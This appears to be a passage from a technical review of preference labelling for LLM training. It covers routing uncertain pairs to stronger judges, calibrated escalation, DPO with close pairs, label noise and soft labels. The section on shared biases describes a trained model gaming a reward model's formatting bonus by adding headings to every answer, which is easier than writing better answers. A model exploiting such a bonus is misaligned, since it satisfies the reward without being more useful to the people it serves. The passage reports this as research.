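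A router of this kind also misses errors on pairs with low uncertainty. On RM-Bench's hard subset, where style is misleading, routing 44.1% of all pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 44.9% to 65.3%. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 78.9%, and the difference comes from pairs the router didn't send.

Every pair in both benchmarks has one answer labelled as better. This makes them a good test of whether the router finds correctable errors, but they can't show whether it avoids wasting calls on equally good answers.

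### Training with routed verdicts

Xu and colleagues then used the router while training a language model, again starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 19,456 prompts, the model wrote four answers, which make six pairs. The training method, RLOO, scores each answer by its average difference from the other three and makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the router sent a pair to DeepSeek-R1, the difference was set to 2 in favour of the answer it judged better, or 0 for a tie.

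At 200 requests a minute, judging all 116,736 pairs would have taken at least 9.7 hours, compared with about 1.8 hours for the 21,363 calls in the largest routed run.

The table gives results for that run and its random counterpart. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates against versions of GPT-4, with the AlpacaEval 2 figures adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Training | Pairs sent | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
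|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Small model's labels only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Random pairs sent | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |
| Most uncertain pairs sent | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |

The gains from routing are too small to be convincing. On Arena-Hard, each win rate has a confidence interval of about 2 points either way, so the intervals for 28.1%, 28.5% and 29.8% all overlap. Those intervals leave out differences between training runs, and Xu and colleagues seem to have trained each version only once. One of their runs, which sent a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge, scored 26.5%, below the run without a judge. Either the extra verdicts did harm or chance can move a result by a point or two.

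The router beat random routing at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, though not always on MT-Bench, so it plausibly has a real but small benefit. Most of the improvement on Arena-Hard came from the small model's own labels, which raised the starting model's score by 3.6 points. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 added another 1.7 points.

### Why a small margin is a weak signal

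Routing on the margin (the gap between the judge's top two scores), as many developers would, did almost no better than random routing in Landesberg's test of best-of-4 selection. The system looked up the reference scores for some of the prompts and picked the best answer on those, keeping the judge's choice on the others. When it could look up 25% of the prompts, average quality was 0.795 with random lookups and 0.796 with lookups on the prompts with the smallest margins. Ideal lookups would have given 0.834.

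In this data the margin had almost no chance of working, because it was zero on the 99% of prompts with a tie for first place. Landesberg's more general explanation is that a judge with a clear favourite was slightly more likely to be right but tended to make worse mistakes when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. This could well happen elsewhere, but the evidence for it is weak if so few prompts had a clear favourite. A labeller that gives continuous scores might have a more useful margin.

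The router did somewhat better when it also used the judge's average score for the four answers as a rough measure of how hard the prompt was. Lookups helped more on prompts with low average scores. With both signals, the router achieved 18% of the possible improvement over random lookups.

Asking the judge for its uncertainty worked better. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge give a 95% confidence interval with each score, and looked up the prompts with the widest intervals. With a 25% budget, this achieved 26% of the possible improvement over random lookups, compared with 5% for the margin:

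(0.808 − 0.798) / (0.836 − 0.798) = 26%

The variation among five repeated scores predicted the gain from a lookup about as well as the interval did, with a correlation of 0.26 for both. Landesberg describes the two as similar for routing but gives no separate figure for the variation. The interval takes much less compute, since it adds about 15 output tokens to each score, while five scores take five times as many calls. The intervals are too narrow, but they still work for routing because it depends only on how they rank by width. The correlation fell to 0.13 on a set of maths problems and 0.10 in another test on 300 prompts, so a developer should check it before relying on it.

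These results look much less favourable to routing than those of Xu and colleagues, mostly because the two use different measures. An ideal router on RM-Bench would send only the pairs that the small model gets wrong and DeepSeek-R1 gets right. With 26.7% of the calls, it could reach at least 88.1% accuracy, the same as having DeepSeek-R1 judge every pair. Xu and colleagues' router reached 76.6% and random routing 73.5%, so the router achieved at most about 21% of the possible improvement over random routing.

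In both studies, sending the stronger labeller about a quarter of the items, chosen by uncertainty, worked about as well as sending it 40% at random. This saves a useful amount if the stronger labeller is expensive. If it costs only a few times as much as the cheap one, sending more pairs at random, or all of them, may be simpler and just as good. Landesberg calls random allocation a strong baseline and recommends it for low-stakes uses.

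Neither study compared routing by unfamiliarity and routing by margin on the same pairs. Xu and colleagues tested their router only against random routing, so their argument for ignoring the margin is sensible but unproven.

Random lookups also let a developer estimate how well the cheap labeller is doing overall. Landesberg estimated the judge's recovery at 23.2% from reference scores on a random 10% of prompts, with an interval from 17.3% to 29.1%. The figure from all 5,000 prompts was 21.0%. Estimates from lookups chosen by margin had 1.2 times the variance of those from random lookups at a 25% budget, and twice the variance at 50%. A developer who routes by uncertainty should therefore still send a small random sample to the stronger labeller.

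### Escalation with a guaranteed agreement rate

A router can also aim for a fixed level of agreement with people and decline the pairs where it can't reach that level. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method that does this with a statistical guarantee.

The developer first chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with humans, and collects human labels for a few hundred pairs. The judge labels the same pairs and gives a confidence score for each verdict. Starting with a very high confidence threshold, the developer counts how often the judge disagrees with the humans on pairs above it and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. The developer then lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last value before the upper limit passes 15%.

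The method uses an upper limit on the disagreement rate because the rate in the sample may be low by chance. If 300 of the labelled pairs are above the threshold, the judge can disagree with the humans on at most about 36 of them (12%) for the upper limit to stay within 15%. This gives the method at least a 90% chance of choosing a threshold that meets the target on new pairs of the same kind.

Jung and colleagues applied this to three judges, which were, from cheapest to most expensive, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each pair goes to the cheapest judge first and moves to the next only if the current judge's confidence is below its threshold. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no label. The method doesn't involve people after calibration, but a developer could send them the unlabelled pairs.

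One way to measure a judge's confidence is to give it five different sets of example preferences, each standing for a different annotator, and average the probabilities from the five prompts. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. Confidence measured this way was better calibrated than the judge's stated confidence or the probability of its verdict from a single prompt.

On Chatbot Arena votes, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the method labelled 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4-turbo supplied 17.5% of the labels, and cheaper judges supplied the rest. When GPT-4-turbo labelled every pair alone, it agreed with people on about 78%. Accepting only the verdicts where GPT-4-turbo's own confidence was above 85% met the target in just 0.1% of the splits. On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90%, the method labelled 55.7% of pairs,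 and GPT-4-turbo supplied 43.5% of the labels.

The savings depend on how the judges measure confidence. With five simulated annotators, meeting the 85% target cost 2.8 times as much as getting one GPT-4-turbo verdict on every pair. With one simulated annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much as the GPT-4-turbo verdicts, and the share of pairs labelled fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. A single simulated annotator therefore seems the better choice for most uses. At an 80% target, the same setup cost about a fifth as much as GPT-4-turbo and labelled 77.6% of pairs.

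The guarantee covers average agreement across all the labelled pairs, so agreement on close pairs could be much lower. For example, an average of 85% could mean 95% agreement on the clearest 70% of pairs and 62% on the rest. The guarantee also depends on new pairs resembling the calibration pairs, though it held when Jung and colleagues calibrated the method on answers from one group of models and tested it on answers from another.

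To reach a high target, the method has to decline most close pairs, because even a perfect judge would fall far short of 85% agreement on them. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of some pairs to see what the judges had declined. With a target of 90%, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on declined pairs, compared with 90.2% on labelled ones. The 81.5% is closer to chance than it looks, because coin flips by so few annotators would give 69% to 75%. The study found no statistically significant evidence that the declined pairs were more similar in wording or length.

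Sending the declined pairs to people is expensive and may not settle them. At the 85% target, about 368,000 of every million pairs would go to human labellers, and a single label would often reflect only the labeller's taste. Several labels per pair would show whether people agree, and where they don't, recording a tie or the split is more accurate than forcing a winner. The judge models in this study are old, and newer ones could probably label more of the pairs that GPT-4-turbo lacked the knowledge to judge, but not those on which people disagree.

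### Labels for the examples that active learning selects

Active learning applies the same idea to training data by requesting labels for the examples that would improve a model most, often those near its decision boundary. The MIT CSAIL course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* illustrate this with a search for the boundary between two classes. Labelling the item in the middle of the remaining range halves that range each time, so the search gets close to the boundary with about 6 labels, while random sampling needs nearly 100. After n labels, the error is proportional to 2⁻ⁿ for the active search and 1/n for random sampling.

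That calculation assumes correct labels, but the search moves towards the items on which labellers make the most mistakes. Suppose the first item is 4 units from the boundary, in units of the labeller's noise, and each later item is half as far away as the one before. Under the Bradley–Terry curve, the chance of a correct label falls from 98% on the first item to 73% on the third and 53% on the sixth. The chance that all six labels are correct is only 12%. A mistake on the sixth hardly matters, since the search is already very near the boundary, but a mistake on the third sends the search to the wrong side, and it cannot return. Active learning with noisy labels therefore needs repeated labels or a more accurate labeller, which uses up part of the saving.

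The RM-Bench results give a rough idea of how accurate a strong model is on examples selected for their uncertainty. Xu and colleagues compare their router to active learning, with DeepSeek-R1 as the labeller. DeepSeek-R1 must have been about 32 points more accurate than the small model on the 44.1% of pairs it received to produce the overall gain, and it would have been about 11 points more accurate on the rest. No accuracy can exceed 100%, which limits how the small model's errors can divide between the two groups. If the selected pairs were also at least as hard for DeepSeek-R1 as the others, it was right on between 75% and 90% of them, while the small model was close to chance. These pairs contain errors that a judge can check, so accuracy could be much lower on selected pairs that differ only slightly in usefulness.

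Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* describes leaving these difficult labels to human experts. According to a summary by joejoe1313 (2025) with the same title, a language model first labels a large pool of examples. Clustering then finds examples that lie close together but have opposite labels, and experts label only those. The developers fine-tune the model on the experts' labels and repeat the process, tracking how well the model agrees with the experts each time.

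In Google Research's experiments, having experts label selected examples reduced the training data from 100,000 examples to fewer than 500 and improved the fine-tuned model's alignment with experts by up to 65%. These figures don't measure how often the first model had mislabelled the selected examples. Paying for experts makes sense with a dataset that small, because one wrong label among 500 is 200 times as large a share of the training data as one among 100,000.

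## Do labels on close pairs help or harm training?

Labels on close pairs could help or harm training. A model in training gains little from a comparison it can already predict, so active learning favours the pairs that are hardest for it to predict. But judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so those labels are also the most likely to teach the model something false.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, both expectations are right, but about different things. A label gives p(1 − p) of statistical information about the size of the quality gap, d, where p is the chance that the label favours the better output. This is 0.25 at d = 0.2 and 0.10 at d = 2, so a label on the closer pair gives more than twice as much information about the gap's size. It gives far less information about which output is better, because it is wrong 45% of the time, compared with 12% at d = 2.

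### What one label does to the learner

When a reward model trains on a labelled pair, it adjusts its scores to increase m, the chosen output's score minus the rejected output's score. The strength of the push depends on the current value of m:

push = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

The push is 0.50 when the two scores are equal and 0.12 when the model already scores the chosen output 2 points higher (m = 2). Flipping the label on that second pair changes m to −2, and the push becomes 0.88 in the wrong direction. A flipped label therefore does the most damage on pairs that the model already judges correctly.

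Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the labels directly. It uses the same formula, but takes the scores from the language model itself:

score of an answer = β × log(its probability now / its probability before training)

β is a constant that the developer sets. Training on a label makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, so a flipped label makes the worse answer more probable relative to the better one. All scores are zero at the start, so every label begins with a push of 0.50, whether the pair is close or clear.

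Over many similar pairs, correct and flipped labels partly cancel. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the average push is:

average push = 1 − ε − 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

It reaches zero when m = ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for 10% wrong labels, 0.85 for 30% and 0.20 for 45%. Random errors therefore weaken the preference the model learns, but don't reverse it unless most labels are wrong. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect parameter shrinkage. On a close pair with d = 0.2, the shrunken value of 0.20 is correct. However, DPO usually has only one label for each pair, so the errors can cancel only across pairs that have something in common.

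### Small margins or large gaps?

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, found that the best pairs to label were those that the model being trained scored as close. They gave Llama 3 8B a first round of DPO, then had it write eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts. From the 28 possible pairs for each prompt, they selected the one with the smallest margin, the one with the largest margin, or an arbitrary one. The margin was the difference between the model's own DPO scores for the two answers. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled the selected pairs.

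After another round of DPO, models trained on the pairs with the smallest margins did best on AlpacaEval 2 and those trained on the pairs with the largest margins did worst, whether PairRM or GPT-4 judged the answers. Ranking pairs across the whole dataset gave the same result. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the model worse. Over three rounds, training on small-margin pairs kept improving the model, while training on randomly selected pairs stopped helping after one or two rounds.

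In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected answers to the UltraFeedback prompts from 30 open models and used a reward model to predict each answer's quality, with an uncertainty range. They then applied different rules, each selecting one pair of answers per prompt for a language model to label. The table shows the gains in percentage points from training on each dataset. The DPO column gives the average gain on four benchmarks, from a starting score of 50.6%, and the last column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, from a starting score of 29.0%.

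| Selection rule | Pairs it favours | Gain from DPO | Gain for a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | Two strong answers | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | Two strong answers | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | A strong answer and a weak one | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points in the DPO column and 2 points in the last column as significant. The two selection rules they designed, DRTS and DeltaUCB, score far higher than the others on DPO. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they beat random selection with 60,000. Much of the lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, but on the other three benchmarks DRTS still gained 8.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for random pairs and 1.6 for InfoMax.

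The two studies trained similar learners but differed in most other respects.

| | Yang and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Llama 3 8B after one round of DPO | Tülu 3 8B, built on Llama 3.1 8B, before any DPO |
| Answers to choose from | Eight from the learner | One from each of 30 models |
| Measure of the gap | The learner's own margin | A separate reward model's prediction |
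| Labeller | PairRM, treated as always right | A language model that scores each answer |

Studies probably disagree mostly because they measure the gap between two answers differently. In Yang and colleagues' data, the learner's preference matched PairRM's label on about 55% of the small-margin pairs and only 61% to 63% of the large-margin ones. If the learner's margin had tracked quality closely, agreement on the large-margin pairs would have been much higher. A small margin therefore mostly meant that the learner hadn't yet learned to tell the two answers apart, and many of those pairs may not have been close in quality.

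Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, tested both measures on the same datasets, with the same labels and learners. Training on the 40% of pairs with the largest gap according to a reward model worked better than training on a random 40%, and so did training on the 40% with the smallest margin according to the learner. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two kinds of margin in UltraFeedback, so a pair can easily have a large gap in quality and a small margin for the learner.

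Huang and colleagues combined the two measures by subtracting one from the other:

potential = size of the reward model's gap − size of the learner's margin

A pair scores highly if one answer is clearly better but the learner doesn't yet rate it that way. Selecting pairs by this measure beat random selection on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 for Gemma 2 9B, and on Arena-Hard by 4.7 and 7.1 points. In a second test with new prompts, it beat selecting by the reward model's gap alone by 2.6 to 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama, but by less than 0.6 for Gemma. The earlier train pair would score highly if the learner misses the error in the arrival time, while the coffee stain pair would score poorly.

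The formula ignores which answer each model prefers, which protects against some label errors. In one example, the reward model wrongly favoured an incorrect answer by 6.2, while the learner favoured the correct one by 5.5. A formula that kept the signs would give this pair a potential of 11.7 and rank it among the most valuable in the dataset, although its label is wrong. Without the signs, the potential is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

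The choice of answers also matters. Eight samples from one model seldom differ as much as answers from 30 models of very different strength, so Yang and colleagues had fewer large quality gaps in their data. Label errors probably matter less, at least in their study. Small margins won when PairRM was also the evaluator, which made its labels correct by definition, and they still won when GPT-4 was the evaluator.

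Part of the harm from close pairs seems specific to DPO. InfoMax tied for the worst selection rule for DPO but was slightly better than random selection for training a reward model. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, Melikidze and colleagues found that random pairs and those from DTS did well, although they needed large datasets. Developers therefore have less reason to avoid close pairs when training a reward model than when using DPO.

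### How large does the gap need to be?

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 2025) varied the gap more systematically. They had seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, answer the same prompts, and made 21 datasets by pairing every model with every other. The larger model's answer was always the chosen one, so no judge was needed to label the pairs. GPT-4o then scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5, and they used these scores to estimate the average gap in each dataset.

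Tülu 3 8B improved more as the average gap between paired answers grew to about 0.55 points, but larger gaps brought no further benefit. The answers didn't have to be better than its own. Training it to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to a 1.5-billion-parameter model's raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2% to 63.4%, although the 3-billion-parameter model scored about the same as Tülu 3 8B did before this training. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much stronger models and GPT-4o's labels, produced a similar average of 63.0%.

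Two of the 21 datasets made the learner worse. In both, the preferred answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model, and the rejected answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model in one and a 14-billion-parameter model in the other. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO made both answers in a pair less probable, which does harm when both are much better than the learner's own. Wrong labels may also be the cause, because when two models are close in strength, the smaller one must often write the better answer. These datasets therefore have more label errors as well as smaller quality gaps, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Relabelling the pairs with a strong judge would help show which was responsible.

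Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters. Its labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on them gave an average of 62.9%, compared with 63.4% for the size rule. So when the typical gap is large, changing about a fifth of the labels can leave the result almost the same, presumably because either choice was reasonable for many of the changed pairs.

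Very large gaps may also harm training. *AIR* (2025), which used Llama 3.1 70B to score answers, compared datasets of similar size and found that gaps of 2 or 3 points worked better than gaps of 1 point or of 4 and above. It attributes the weaker results to noise at the small gaps and to overfitting on pairs that are too easy at the large ones. Geng and colleagues found a plateau instead of a decline, but they measured average gaps between models, which hide the spread among individual pairs.

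### Does a stronger labeller make a better model?

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, found almost no difference between models trained on labels from better and worse labellers. If label errors on close pairs did serious harm, the better labellers should have produced noticeably better models. Tao and Li split a dataset of 100,000 human-labelled pairs of chat answers, trained three labellers on the human labels in one part, and had them relabel the rest. GPT-4 also labelled the second part, but only from a prompt. They then used DPO to train a small language model, OPT-1.3B, on each set of labels, and scored its answers with a large reward model.

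| Source of the labels | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.91 |
| GPT-4, from a prompt | 4.52 |
| Human annotators | 4.63 |

The learner's size had a much larger effect. With labels from OPT-125M, a learner with 13 billion parameters scored 6.91. Unlike GPT-4, the other models had learned what these particular annotators liked, so GPT-4's low score doesn't show that it judged badly. OPT-1.3B may also have been too small a learner to benefit from better labels.

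The differences may also be small because much of the disagreement between labellers was probably on close pairs where the choice mattered little. Tao and Li found that OPT-125M and GPT-4 both became less consistent when two answers differed only subtly. Where OPT-125M disagreed with the human annotators, its choice was better in nearly half the cases. The small gains that Xu and colleagues got from sending uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 also fit this explanation. It wouldn't apply to pairs with a hidden error, such as those in JudgeBench, where the choice matters more.

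### Random errors and shared biases

Researchers usually test the effect of label errors by flipping labels at random. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), each 10-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, and was harmful only when labels were completely random. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of the labels lowered the accuracy of a DPO model's preferences from 63.6% to 55.2%.

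The loss can be larger. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models trained on partly flipped labels with a DPO model trained on the original ones, so a 50% win rate would mean no harm. DPO's win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30%. Artificial flips affect easy pairs as often as close ones, and a wrong label on an easy pair is more misleading. A real judge with a 10% error rate may therefore do less harm than these flips did, provided its errors are random.

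More data doesn't cancel a shared bias. Suppose a reward model trains on pairs of equally good answers in which one has headings and the other doesn't. If the judge chooses at random, the reward model should learn no bonus for headings. If the judge picks the answer with headings 53% of the time, the bonus that best fits its labels is ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.2, which is larger than the bonus. With 10,000 pairs, it is 0.02, so the reward model learns the bias quite precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same shift from 50% to 53% to argue that a reward model will absorb any bias that pushes labels in a consistent direction.

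The trained model can then exploit the 0.12 bonus by adding headings to every answer, which is easier than writing better answers.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) added pairs with a deliberate formatting bias to a reward model's training data. These pairs significantly shifted the reward model's preferences even when they made up less than 1% of the data. Best-of-n selection, DPO and PPO (a reinforcement learning method) all exploited the shift, particularly when the language model produced new answers during training. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), which used the same protocol, describes the biased pairs. In 0.7% of the training pairs, both answers had identical text and the label favoured the one in bold. In another 1.4%, the label favoured an answer formatted as a list.

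Pairs with identical text are the closest possible, and so few of them have such an effect because only formatting can explain their labels. All of the training signal from these pairs therefore rewards formatting, whereas random errors on other pairs reward it about as often as they penalise it. The contrast between 1% biased labels and 30% random ones is still rough, because the studies of biased labels measure a single preference while the studies of random flips measure overall quality, and a reward model can score bold text higher and still be right about most pairs.

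DPO can greatly exaggerate a small but consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers. Geng and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.2 3B on pairs where the chosen answer had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, with nearly every word made a heading. When both answers had three headings, the average hardly changed, at 6.1. So if a judge breaks near-ties in favour of the slightly more formatted answer, a model trained on its labels may learn to use much more formatting than any answer the judge preferred.

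Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained models on human labels from MultiPref, whose annotators favoured formatting, and found that DPO learned this preference. At its published strength, a method that penalised only length shortened the answers to 138 tokens but raised the rate of markdown formatting to 0.70, against 0.62 with ordinary DPO. The study's own method nearly removed the formatting bias in its smaller model and halved it in an 8-billion-parameter one, but it requires the developer to name the biased feature beforehand.

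### Soft labels

Training on the label "A is better" keeps increasing the margin m between the two scores, even if the judge barely preferred A. A soft label instead records the probability that A is preferred. With a label of 0.55, the push on the margin is 0.55 − 1/(1 + exp(−m)), which reaches zero at m = 0.20, the correct margin for that probability. A tie becomes a label of 0.5, which pulls the two scores together.

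A soft label is only as accurate as the probability it is based on. In the Landesberg calibration data described earlier, verdicts with a token probability of 98% were right about 61% of the time. Using 0.98 as the label would push the margin towards 3.9, but an accuracy of 61% justifies only about 0.45. Stated probabilities or split votes are a safer source of soft labels if they are rescaled against trusted labels.

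How the loss uses the soft label also matters. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared three methods on a planning task with artificial label noise. The table shows win rates against answers from PaLM 2-L, a Google model.

| Method | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with hard labels | 83.0% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| cDPO, ordinary soft labels | 73.4% | 71.7% | 70.6% |
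| GDPO, the paper's method | 84.3% | 82.8% | 81.1% |

Ordinary soft labels did about 10 points worse than hard ones. GDPO, which reduces the training signal as a label approaches 0.5, did only 1.3 to 1.5 points better than DPO. Soft labels describe close pairs more accurately than hard ones, but these results suggest they won't produce a much better model.

### Weighting and filtering

Another approach corrects the loss for a known error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook, gives the formula for robust DPO, where L is the ordinary loss and ε is the share of flipped labels:

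corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × L(label as given) − ε × L(label reversed)) / (1 − 2ε)

At an error rate of ε = 0.1, the corrected loss is 1.125 times the ordinary loss minus 0.125 times the loss with the label reversed. At ε = 0.45, a realistic rate for close pairs, the multipliers are 5.5 and 4.5. The corrected loss is then a small difference between two large terms, so chance affects it much more. The formula also uses the same error rate for every pair, close or clear. In *ROPO* (2024), neither this correction nor label smoothing reliably protected DPO from label noise.

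Giving less weight to labels that look unreliable seems to work better. With 20% of labels flipped, ROPO's method lost at most 2.4% of its win rate, while DPO lost up to 14.4%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports win rates of 53% to 55%, as judged by a reward model, against DPO trained on clean labels, even with 30% of its own labels flipped. The flips were random, so these results don't show that weighting removes a bias the labels share. It may not, because biased labels agree with one another and so look reliable.

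Deng and colleagues filter the data instead. They estimate the probability that each label is right from two or more sources, such as a reward model and a small DPO model, and combine them:

combined probability = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

If the two sources give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the combined probability is 0.86. If they give 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.5, and the pair ranks lower. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback beat training on all of it by 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2. The formula assumes that the sources make independent errors, so two sources that both favour long answers would make a wrong label look more certain.

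Deng and colleagues favour large DPO margins, whereas Yang and colleagues favour small ones, but they use the margins for different purposes. Deng and colleagues train a separate small model on some of the labels and use its margin as further evidence of whether each label is right. Yang and colleagues use the learner's own margin, before any labelling, to find out what it hasn't yet learned.

Dropping pairs can also remove useful data. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, removing the deliberately biased pairs only partly removed the formatting bias and substantially lowered accuracy on RewardBench. Those pairs were only about 2% of the data, so the large drop is surprising and the result needs replication. Dropping pairs where the judge's preference changes when the responses are swapped is simpler, but it doesn't remove length bias.

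On questions with a definite answer, a model can check its own consistency. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer each question several times and treats its most common answer as chosen and its rarest as rejected. If 6 of 8 answers to a question about a train give the same arrival time, the consistency is 0.75. Pairs above a threshold go directly into the training data, and the least consistent of the others go to a trusted labeller. A model can repeat the same mistake every time, so the labeller also receives some consistent pairs whose questions look unlike those the model is known to have answered correctly.

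They also derive how much the learner's own labels can add to trusted ones. If there are N trusted labels and M automatic labels with a random error rate of ε, then, under the theorem's assumptions, adding the automatic labels reduces the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one by a factor of at least:

√(1 + M(1 − 2ε)² / N)

Suppose a developer has 1,000 trusted labels and adds 10,000 automatic ones. At a 10% error rate, each automatic label is worth 0.64 of a trusted one, and adding them reduces the shortfall by a factor of 2.7. At the 45% error rate of a close pair with d = 0.2, each is worth only 0.01 of a trusted one, and the shortfall falls by a factor of only 1.05. So random errors make automatic labels on close pairs nearly worthless, but not harmful. The theorem doesn't cover biased errors.

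On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), four rounds of this method raised one model's accuracy from 23.5% to 43.6%, compared with 39.4% for the best alternative and 34.6% for random selection. The method also generates new questions, so the consistency filter may account for only part of the lead. The method needs questions with a final answer on which several samples can agree, so it would suit the train question but not the choice between two sound ways to remove a coffee stain.
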